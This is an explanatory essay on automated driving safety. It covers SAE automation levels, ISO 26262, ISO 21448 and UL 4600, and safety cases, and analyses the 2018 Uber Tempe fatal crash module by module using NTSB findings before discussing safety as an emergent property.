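# Safety as an emergent property of automated driving systems, and the limits of arguing from safe components

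## How automated cars are built and how their safety is argued

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle. That task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users, but not choosing where to go. The 2021 text is still current, though the publishers list its twin edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

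SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may call on a person to take over. A Level 4 system, like those in today's driverless taxis, must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state, without human help when it cannot continue. In SAE's example, a driverless car in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. Stopping in the lane can also count as a minimal risk condition, depending on the failure and the location.

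A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers designed it. These can include geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Any claim that a Level 4 car is safe therefore applies only within its domain. Changes during a trip, such as rain setting in or dirt covering the lane markings, can take the car outside that domain, and the ADS itself has to determine when a change is serious enough to stop for.

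### One pedestrian in a modular stack

The traditional design for driving software is a modular stack, which separates perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data many times a second. In Autoware, an open-source stack with public documentation, a detector processes these data frame by frame and outputs the position, orientation and velocity of each object it finds. Classification adds a label such as "pedestrian", which matters because the software that forecasts movement will usually treat a pedestrian differently from a parked car. Tracking then links detections across frames, so that the system treats a pedestrian detected in successive frames as one person with a history of movement. If the detector's output suddenly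 drops out, Autoware feeds the tracker's output back to keep the object on the list.

Prediction extends the woman's track into the future. In Autoware's design for the perception component, planning then receives a list of objects, each with its class, shape and predicted paths. Planning also receives a coarser map of where obstacles are, a grid of the areas hidden from the sensors, and the state of the traffic lights. It receives little about the woman herself beyond a label, an outline and some candidate paths, and nothing about whether she is looking at her phone.

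*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps after that in a fully automated car at the German supplier Continental. A driving-strategy module picks the manoeuvre, here slowing down to let her cross. A trajectory planner works out a path and speed that avoid a collision. The motion controller converts that trajectory into torque requests, and the brakes, steering and engine carry them out.

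Each of these parts is a component, meaning that it has its own specification of what it must do and under what conditions. People with an assigned role, such as a remote assistant, are components too. An interface is what one component passes to another, together with the rules for interpreting it. These rules are easy to overlook. For example, a predicted path might be the single most likely one or one of several, and it might start from when the camera captured the image or from when the software finished processing it. A planner built on the wrong interpretation would still receive well-formed messages.

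Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If the brakes take effect half a second after her first step, it stops after 19 metres, with 21 to spare. If they take two seconds, it stops roughly where she is standing. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared, a two-second delay means it hits her at about 30 km/h. Whether the car stops in time depends on the sum of all the delays, the speed the planner chose before she appeared, and the road surface, so no single module's output determines it.

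An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this chain with a single neural network, trained as one piece to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The network need not contain a message listing a pedestrian's label and path, so engineers may have no ready-made point for testing detection separately from planning. Many designs fall between the two. Autoware's documentation describes a "diffusion planner" that takes tracked objects before the prediction step, which shifts the boundary between prediction and planning. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the Japanese company TIER IV had laid out a roadmap for a hybrid Autoware 2.0.

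### Hazards, failures and wrong specifications

Safety engineers distinguish accidents from hazards. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident when it coincides with the worst conditions in the surroundings. A car is in a hazardous state if it passes a parked van too fast to stop for someone stepping out from behind it, even if nobody is there. Engineers can control the car's speed but not whether someone steps out.

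Automotive practice has also used a narrower definition of a hazard. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Under this definition, the car passing the van presents no hazard unless something in it malfunctions. The difference matters because an analyst who starts from the narrower definition will look for things that break.

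A failure happens when a component stops doing what its specification requires, such as when a camera goes dark because a cable has come loose, or a pump delivers half the brake pressure it should. But the specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the brake specification sets a required deceleration only for dry asphalt, but the operational design domain includes rain. The brakes could pass every test and the car could still hit someone on a wet road. Fitting new brakes of the same design would not fix this. Engineers would have to change the requirement or make the planner drive more slowly in the wet.

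Definitions of a fault vary. In *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of safety engineering, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) divide faults into random ones, such as ageing electronics, and systematic ones, which come from mistakes in development and include wrong specifications. They also describe a warehouse robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it lacks a function to stop early for moving obstacles. They concede that whether the missing function is a systematic fault depends on how one classifies faults. Either way, testing a component against its specification can expose a failure but not something the specification left out.

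Machine-learned components make it harder to say whether a component has failed. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and light, so a detector's specification may have to be a rate, such as finding at least 999 of every 1,000 people in a test set. A detector that meets this specification can still miss a woman at the kerb, and it seems odd to call that either a failure or a success. SAE defines routine operation as any driving within the operational design domain while no relevant system failure is occurring, including responses to safety-critical events, so a car can hit someone during routine operation.

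### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers list what could happen if a function malfunctions, then rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well those involved could still control it. The ratings determine one of four integrity levels, from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. The second edition, from 2018, remains in force, and a third is being drafted. Its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is a working draft, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was at the same stage in March 2026.

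Abdulkhaleq and colleagues argued that following ISO 26262 does not make a product safe, because a safe product must also be free of hazards when nothing malfunctions. Five years later, in 2022, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), which covers such hazards. They arise from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electronic parts. For example, a working camera's software may not recognise a person carrying a mattress. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that can come from remote operation or assistance. It explicitly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, such as a loose camera cable. The first edition is still current, and ISO opened work on a draft revision in July 2026.

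The 2022 standard already covers the possibility that a car can be dangerous with every part in working order, so critics of component-based safety engineering cannot fairly accuse the industry's standards of omitting it. Developers still have the harder task of showing that they have found all the insufficiencies that matter.

UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, instead requires manufacturers to produce a safety case. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks. UL Standards & Engagement announced that edition in March 2023 in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and a standards catalogue still listed it as the most recent in June 2026. The standard applies to Levels 4 and 5 and, according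 to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, to the portion of Level 3 that does not involve the driver.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines it similarly and describes Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way of drawing such arguments. Each diagram starts with a high-level goal and splits it into subgoals, showing the strategy that connects them, until every branch ends in a piece of evidence.

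A simple safety case for the woman at the kerb might start with the claim that, anywhere in its operational design domain, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps into its lane 40 metres or more ahead. The argument is that the car never exceeds 50 km/h there, braking begins within half a second of her first step, and the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, which together give a stopping distance of 19 metres. The evidence is speed logs, software timing tests and brake-test measurements.

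The claim could be false even if all of that evidence is accurate. The brake test may have taken place on dry asphalt. The timing tests may have used a street with ten people, while a crowded crossing has two hundred, which slows the software down. The half second may start only once the detector has labelled her a pedestrian, and no test may cover the time before that. In each case, the gap is in the inference from the evidence to the claim. Drawing the argument as a diagram can help people notice such a gap, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* cautions that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

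Gleirscher and Kugele distinguish the claim that a system is free of some hazard from the claim that its development process complied with some standard. A certificate of compliance is direct evidence only for the claim about process. Using it to support the claim about the hazard requires a further argument that following the process removes the hazard. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) makes the related point that compiling the documents required by standards used to serve as a case for safety, but is no longer enough for automated cars. Researchers have also started to adapt reusable argument templates to newer designs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which are networks that combine camera images and language to produce driving actions.

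Regulators have set different thresholds for "acceptably safe". Gleirscher and Kugele cite British and Australian rules under which a system counts as safe once any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it was worth. The first global regulation for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, requires manufacturers to show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. The systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation uses a safety-case approach. In its summary of one of the proposals behind the regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a safety case, supported by simulation,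 track tests and road tests, which shows that the system can perform the entire driving task safely.

A safety case makes a claim about the whole car, but much of the evidence a manufacturer can gather most cheaply is about parts, because different suppliers make them, different teams test them, and a software update may change only one module. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how to break system safety down into separate local concerns. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most of the profession's tools, now 50 to 70 years old, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. If Leveson is right, a safety case can contain sound evidence about every component and still omit a way the car could hurt someone. This leaves open when evidence about the parts supports a claim about the whole.

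## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, component by component

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own ADS. The ADS was driving, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

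*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what each part of the car was doing in the seconds before the impact. The crash can therefore be used to check how evidence about the parts relates to the safety of the whole. The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

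Uber's ADS was still under development. It had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it drove only on routes that Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg crossed 380 feet (116 metres) south of the nearest crosswalk. The median had signs against pedestrian crossing, but it also had a decorative X of red brick that looked like a path.

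### The last six seconds

The NTSB built this timeline from the car's logs. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object, and "left lane" means the lane next to the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static, outside the car's path | Lidar detects her, with no history or speed |
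| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Label unchanged, so history counts |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Each new label removes the history |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | New label, so no history |
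| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label unchanged, so history counts |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; one second of suppressed braking begins |
| about 1 | | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
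| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |

The operator began looking down towards the centre console about six seconds before the impact and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. The car slowed slightly before the final second because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The sensors therefore had her in view for nearly all of the six seconds, and the trouble began with how the software processed their data.

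### How the software kept losing her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history, the record of where the sensors had already seen the object. The goal came from the object's label, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was given the goal of travelling along that lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, describes what happened when a label changed or supplied no goal.

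When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's history and predicted its path as though the object had just appeared. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still project a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed as long as the label "pedestrian" did not change.

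Herzberg's successive positions showed her crossing the road from left to right, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a label had lasted long enough for the software to use some of her earlier positions, but it assumed the wrong goal. It predicted that she would continue up the left lane, first as a vehicle and later as a bicycle.

The planner worked from these predictions. At 1.5 seconds before impact, they showed an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, so the planner set a path around it on the right. That plan was sensible for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right, into the car's planned path, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

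The NTSB does not report why Uber designed its system to discard an object's history whenever the object was relabelled. The rule could be useful when a tracker confuses two objects, because the old history then belongs to the wrong one. But it works well only if labels rarely change, and the classifier kept changing its label for a woman walking beside a bicycle. Those changes would have mattered much less if the predictor had kept her history.

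In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message sent to a mailing list for safety engineers shortly before the final report came out, Driscoll (2019) questioned the industry's preoccupation with labels. Driscoll suggested that, to avoid collisions, a car may only need to distinguish things it must not hit from things it can, such as blown snow or plastic bags. That seems too simple for prediction, where labels matter, but it describes a fallback that Uber's software lacked: braking for anything solid on a converging course, whatever its label.

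### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began.

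If the hazard was still there after that second and the operator had not acted, the software checked whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Together, these rules allowed hard braking in very few cases. They defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within the limits would not be enough. If a car keeps approaching a stationary obstacle at nearly the same speed for another second, it then needs to brake even harder. So the software would brake up to its limits only if the obstacle had moved during that second or if it had revised its estimate of the danger.

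Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. This was a real concern. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, had pointed out in the message Driscoll was answering that cars that slam on the brakes where human drivers would not are likely to get hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended Uber's. The NTSB does not report how many of those followed sudden braking.

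The XC90 also came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking system, sold as City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber, with Volvo's help, had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, and the two companies gave the NTSB two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to give one command priority if both systems tried to brake at once.

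Both reasons concern interfaces. Each system might have worked well alone, but nobody had yet specified how they would share the radio band and the brakes. In the message that Driscoll quoted, Ladkin thought there were good reasons to turn off one of two duplicate safety systems, because analysing every way they might interact can be a huge task. However, the system left running will handle some situations worse than the other would have. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities.

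### What the brakes could still have done

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Based on the logged speeds, the car was then about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The estimates below assume that the car was not already slowing and starts braking at that moment, with no delay in the computer or the brakes. They also assume that Herzberg stays where the car hit her.

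If the 7 m/s² cap had been the only limit, the impact speed v would follow from v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, which gives about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash* reports a similar estimate of 15 mph from Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars. Smith assumed braking at 6.5 m/s² over about 25 metres, in line with the NTSB's early findings.

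Adding the 5 m/s³ jerk limit greatly changes the result. After t seconds the deceleration is only 5t, so the speed is 19.3 − 2.5t² and the distance covered is 19.3t − (5/6)t³. The car covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds and hits Herzberg at about 15.5 m/s, or 35 mph. The deceleration would take 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² cap, so the cap has no effect.

After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, after covering 6.6 metres and slowing to 18.1 m/s. It would then have braked at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres and hit Herzberg at about 10.4 m/s, or 23 mph.

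The car did none of this because the other two rules kept it from braking hard. This table shows what changing the rules one at a time and then together would have done.

| Change to Uber's rules | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Remove the one-second suppression only | 39 mph or slightly less, because the software still would not brake hard for an unavoidable crash |
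| Allow hard braking to soften a crash, but keep the suppression | About 39 mph, because only 0.2 seconds remain |
| Raise the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ only | 39 mph |
| Remove the suppression and allow braking to soften a crash | 35 mph |
| Make both of those changes and raise the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Make both of those changes and remove the jerk limit | 17 mph |

Any one of these changes alone would hardly have helped in this crash. Removing the suppression would at least have triggered the alert a second earlier. With the suppression in place, braking in the last 0.2 seconds under the original jerk limit would have slowed the car by about 0.2 mph.

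These differences could determine whether a pedestrian survives. Jalopnik cites figures, based on a 2011 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, that put a pedestrian's risk of death at 45 per cent at 40 mph and 4 per cent at 15 mph.

The estimates are rough because the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s², and counting that would reduce the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. Herzberg was also moving. In the 17 mph case, the car would have arrived nearly half a second later, and at 1.5 m/s she would have walked about 0.7 metres further. The right front of the car struck her as she walked to the right, so the car might have narrowly missed her in the slower cases.

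The braking limits would have been adequate if the prediction had been right a little earlier. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling up the left lane, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Even with the original limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, it needed about 42 metres to stop. With a correct prediction at that moment, the situation would not have met Uber's definition of an emergency, so the software would not have suppressed braking.

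### Simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated for the NTSB what City Safety would have done. It tried 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles, and assumed the sensors worked ideally. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

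This probably overstates City Safety's performance. According to the NTSB, the system could prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so an impact below 10 mph would mean a reduction of more than 33 mph. However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

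Neither result shows what would have happened if Uber had left City Safety on. The two systems' radars would still have shared frequencies, and an assumption of ideal sensors excludes the interference that Uber and Volvo were worried about. Uber had to integrate the two systems before it could use both. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority in which circumstances.

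Uber ran a simulation that fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

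Uber had changed all the rules described above. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also dropped action suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Because the new version included other changes too, the simulation cannot show which change mattered most. Uber also ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Still, the simulation used the original sensor data, so it is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to identify Herzberg in time.

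Removing the suppression could have brought back the false alarms it was meant to prevent. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in them. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so that result is weak evidence of how the software would behave at 45 mph.

### Did each component meet its specification?

The NTSB's reports describe how Uber designed its software to behave but do not give written requirements for each module, so some of the judgements below are approximate.

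The sensors and the car's hardware appear to have worked. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* stated that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally and that there were no faults or diagnostic messages. The final report adds that inspectors found no defects in the brakes, lights or tyres that could have affected the car's performance. However, a fault log records only what engineers have written checks for. The software relabelled the same woman repeatedly within four seconds, which evidently did not count as a fault.

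The classifier is harder to judge. It had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to Herzberg, so in the ordinary sense it misclassified her. However, a specification written as a success rate would allow a single miss.

The NTSB also gives inconsistent explanations for the missing label. In one passage, it attributes the omission to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. In others, it connects the crosswalk rule only with goals, explaining that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of jaywalking. The second explanation fits the technical description better, and it implies that the missing label was a perception error.

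The prediction software followed its rules, but those rules included no goal for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way and trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, would class this omission as an insufficiency in the specification.

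The emergency logic also worked as Uber had designed it. It suppressed braking for one second, determined that it could not avoid the crash within its limits, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. City Safety was off, as Uber intended.

The operator did not do her job as Uber had specified it. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber banned hand-held phone use while driving and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console where the phone was for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

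An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road, well above the software's braking limit.

But the operator would have had to act before the software detected any emergency. At 1.2 seconds before impact, even braking to a stop at 0.92 g would have taken about 20.7 of the remaining 22.3 metres, leaving the operator less than a tenth of a second to react. The one-second pause therefore gave the operator time to take over only if they had already seen the danger without relying on the car to notice it first.

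Uber also required the operator to pay constant attention, which people struggle to do. The NTSB reviewed research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it seldom fails, and concluded that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring. As automation improves, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice a failure. This operator had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Streaming a show was still a deliberate breach of the rules, but the research suggests that a safety argument should not have relied on one person's constant attention without checking that the person was paying attention.

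Uber could check on its operators through a camera facing them in each car. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews did find 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary scheme listed phone use at the wheel as a ground for termination. In late 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

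Uber's oversight mostly had no specification, so it is difficult to say whether it met one. The company had no formal safety plan, no operational safety division and no safety manager for its road tests. It sometimes ignored the written policies it did have. For example, it did not test the operator for drugs after the crash, although its policy required this.

The crash is not a clear example of an interaction accident, in which all the components behave as specified but the combination is unsafe. The operator broke explicit rules, and the classifier arguably failed at its task. Several other components followed specifications that were wrong for the situation, and whether that counts as an interaction problem depends partly on how the term is defined.

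Better checks on individual components could have prevented this crash. Regular review of the camera footage might have caught the operator's inattention, and a test with people pushing bicycles might have revealed the unstable labels. But the prediction and emergency rules would have passed tests against their own specifications. Finding the problems there required asking what the prediction software would do with labels that kept changing, and what the emergency rules would then do with a prediction that came too late.

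### What the NTSB concluded and what changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

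That statement does not name the software. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will have limitations and will fail, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around it. In its detailed findings, the NTSB does criticise the design. It concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and that the danger was increased both by designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable and by the loss of Volvo's systems. Emphasising the safeguards is a fair way to judge a test programme with a human supervisor. For a driverless car, the explanation would have to give the same software limitations much more weight, because nobody would be in the driver's seat to compensate for them.

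The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled out of court with the victim's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported.

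Uber also changed how it ran its tests. It returned to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It limited time in that seat to four hours per shift and set up a safety department separate from the engineers developing the ADS. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

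Tempe replaced the brick path on the median with rocks that are hard to walk on, and added more signs. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but by November 2019 it had not changed its rules for other companies. The NTSB pointed out that those companies could still test the way Uber had.

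## What it means to call safety an emergent property

At Tempe, several parts of Uber's software followed the rules Uber had given them, and the car still killed a pedestrian. Safety engineers who study such accidents often call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system, depends on how the parts interact, and cannot be determined by examining each part separately. The term comes from systems theory, and engineers use it for claims that differ considerably in strength.

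*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the best-known version of this idea: "Safety can be determined only in the context of the whole." An engineer can find out how dependably a valve opens by testing it on a bench. But in Leveson's view, it makes no sense to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it belongs to and what the other components do. Similarly, a gun is as dependable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but it is far more dangerous in the mall.

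Safety in a complex system must depend on both how its components behave and how they interact, since a car with a burst brake line is unsafe however well everything else fits together. Leveson and Thomas (2018) take this view in their handbook for the hazard analysis method STPA, but a few pages earlier they write that safety depends on interactions among components and not on how individual components behave.

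### Safety and reliability

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that delivers its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic gas is reliable but unsafe.

An unreliable system can also be safe. A driverless shuttle on a fenced track might fail its self-test ten times a day, and each time brake gently and wait for a technician. It would be poor transport, but it would hurt nobody. On a motorway, the same shuttle would stop just as often, and some of those stops would cause rear-end collisions.

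Improving one property can make the other worse. In Leveson's example, strengthening a pressure tank makes it rupture less often, but at a higher pressure and with greater damage when it does. Similarly, Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was meant to reduce needless stops, but it also delayed necessary ones.

Leveson concedes that the contrast is slightly oversimplified, because heat or magnetic interference can also affect a component's reliability. Engineers can usually reproduce those conditions on a test bench, but the conditions that matter for safety include the rest of the car and the street.

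### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose b₁, …, bₙ describe how each component of a car responds to every possible input, w describes how the components connect, and E describes the surroundings. The car's safety is then some function F(b₁, …, bₙ, w, E).

The most modest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that safety depends on interactions and context. F can change when w or E changes, even if every component behaves as before.

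A more troublesome claim is that engineers cannot work out safety from the component specifications they have. A specification permits a range of behaviours, and nobody has a complete description of w or E. Two cars could therefore meet all the same component specifications even though only one is safe. For example, if the specification omits the start time of a predicted path, a planner whose assumed start time is off by 0.2 seconds will misplace a car travelling at 50 km/h by 2.8 metres.

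The strongest claim is that even someone who knew every b, w and E could not derive whether the car is safe. None of the accidents discussed here supports this claim. After the NTSB published the details of the Tempe crash, school-level mechanics was enough to estimate the impact speed under different rules.

Leveson's example of an emergent property is the shape of an apple, which the apple's cells eventually explain, although "shape" is not a term for describing cells. The example does not support the ambitious claim, though her wording sometimes suggests it, as when *Engineering a Safer World* calls emergent properties "irreducible". Her usage follows the systems theorist Peter Checkland, whose definition appears in *Emergence (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers. It covers properties that are meaningful only when attributed to the whole, and a property can fit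 this definition and still follow from the parts.

The engineering case does not depend on the ambitious claim, and would be weaker if that claim were true. Leveson and Thomas promise that analysts using STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early in development. Analysts could not do this if nobody could trace how interactions among the parts produce a hazard.

### Emergent, or just unexpected?

Researchers have not settled on a definition of emergence, as Axelsson (2022) observes in a review for systems engineers. Many distinguish strong from weak emergence. A 2022 presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, defines a strongly emergent phenomenon as one that nobody could deduce from the elements even in principle, which matches the ambitious claim above. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby describes weak emergence as behaviour of the whole that one can compute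 from the parts, but only by simulation.

The behavior of a car in dense traffic may well be weakly emergent in this sense. But simulation does not solve the separate problem of incomplete specifications, because a simulator built from an incomplete specification has the same gap.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues (2016) call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts, whether or not an observer can predict it. Their example is a booking program in which some processes reserve access to the payment record and then to the seat, while others do so in the opposite order. If all the processes use the same order, they run indefinitely. When both types run together, one process can hold the payment record while it waits for the seat, and another can hold the seat while it waits for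 the payment record. Both then wait forever, a condition called deadlock. Computer scientists have fully understood deadlock since about 1970, but Kopetz and colleagues still count it as emergent.

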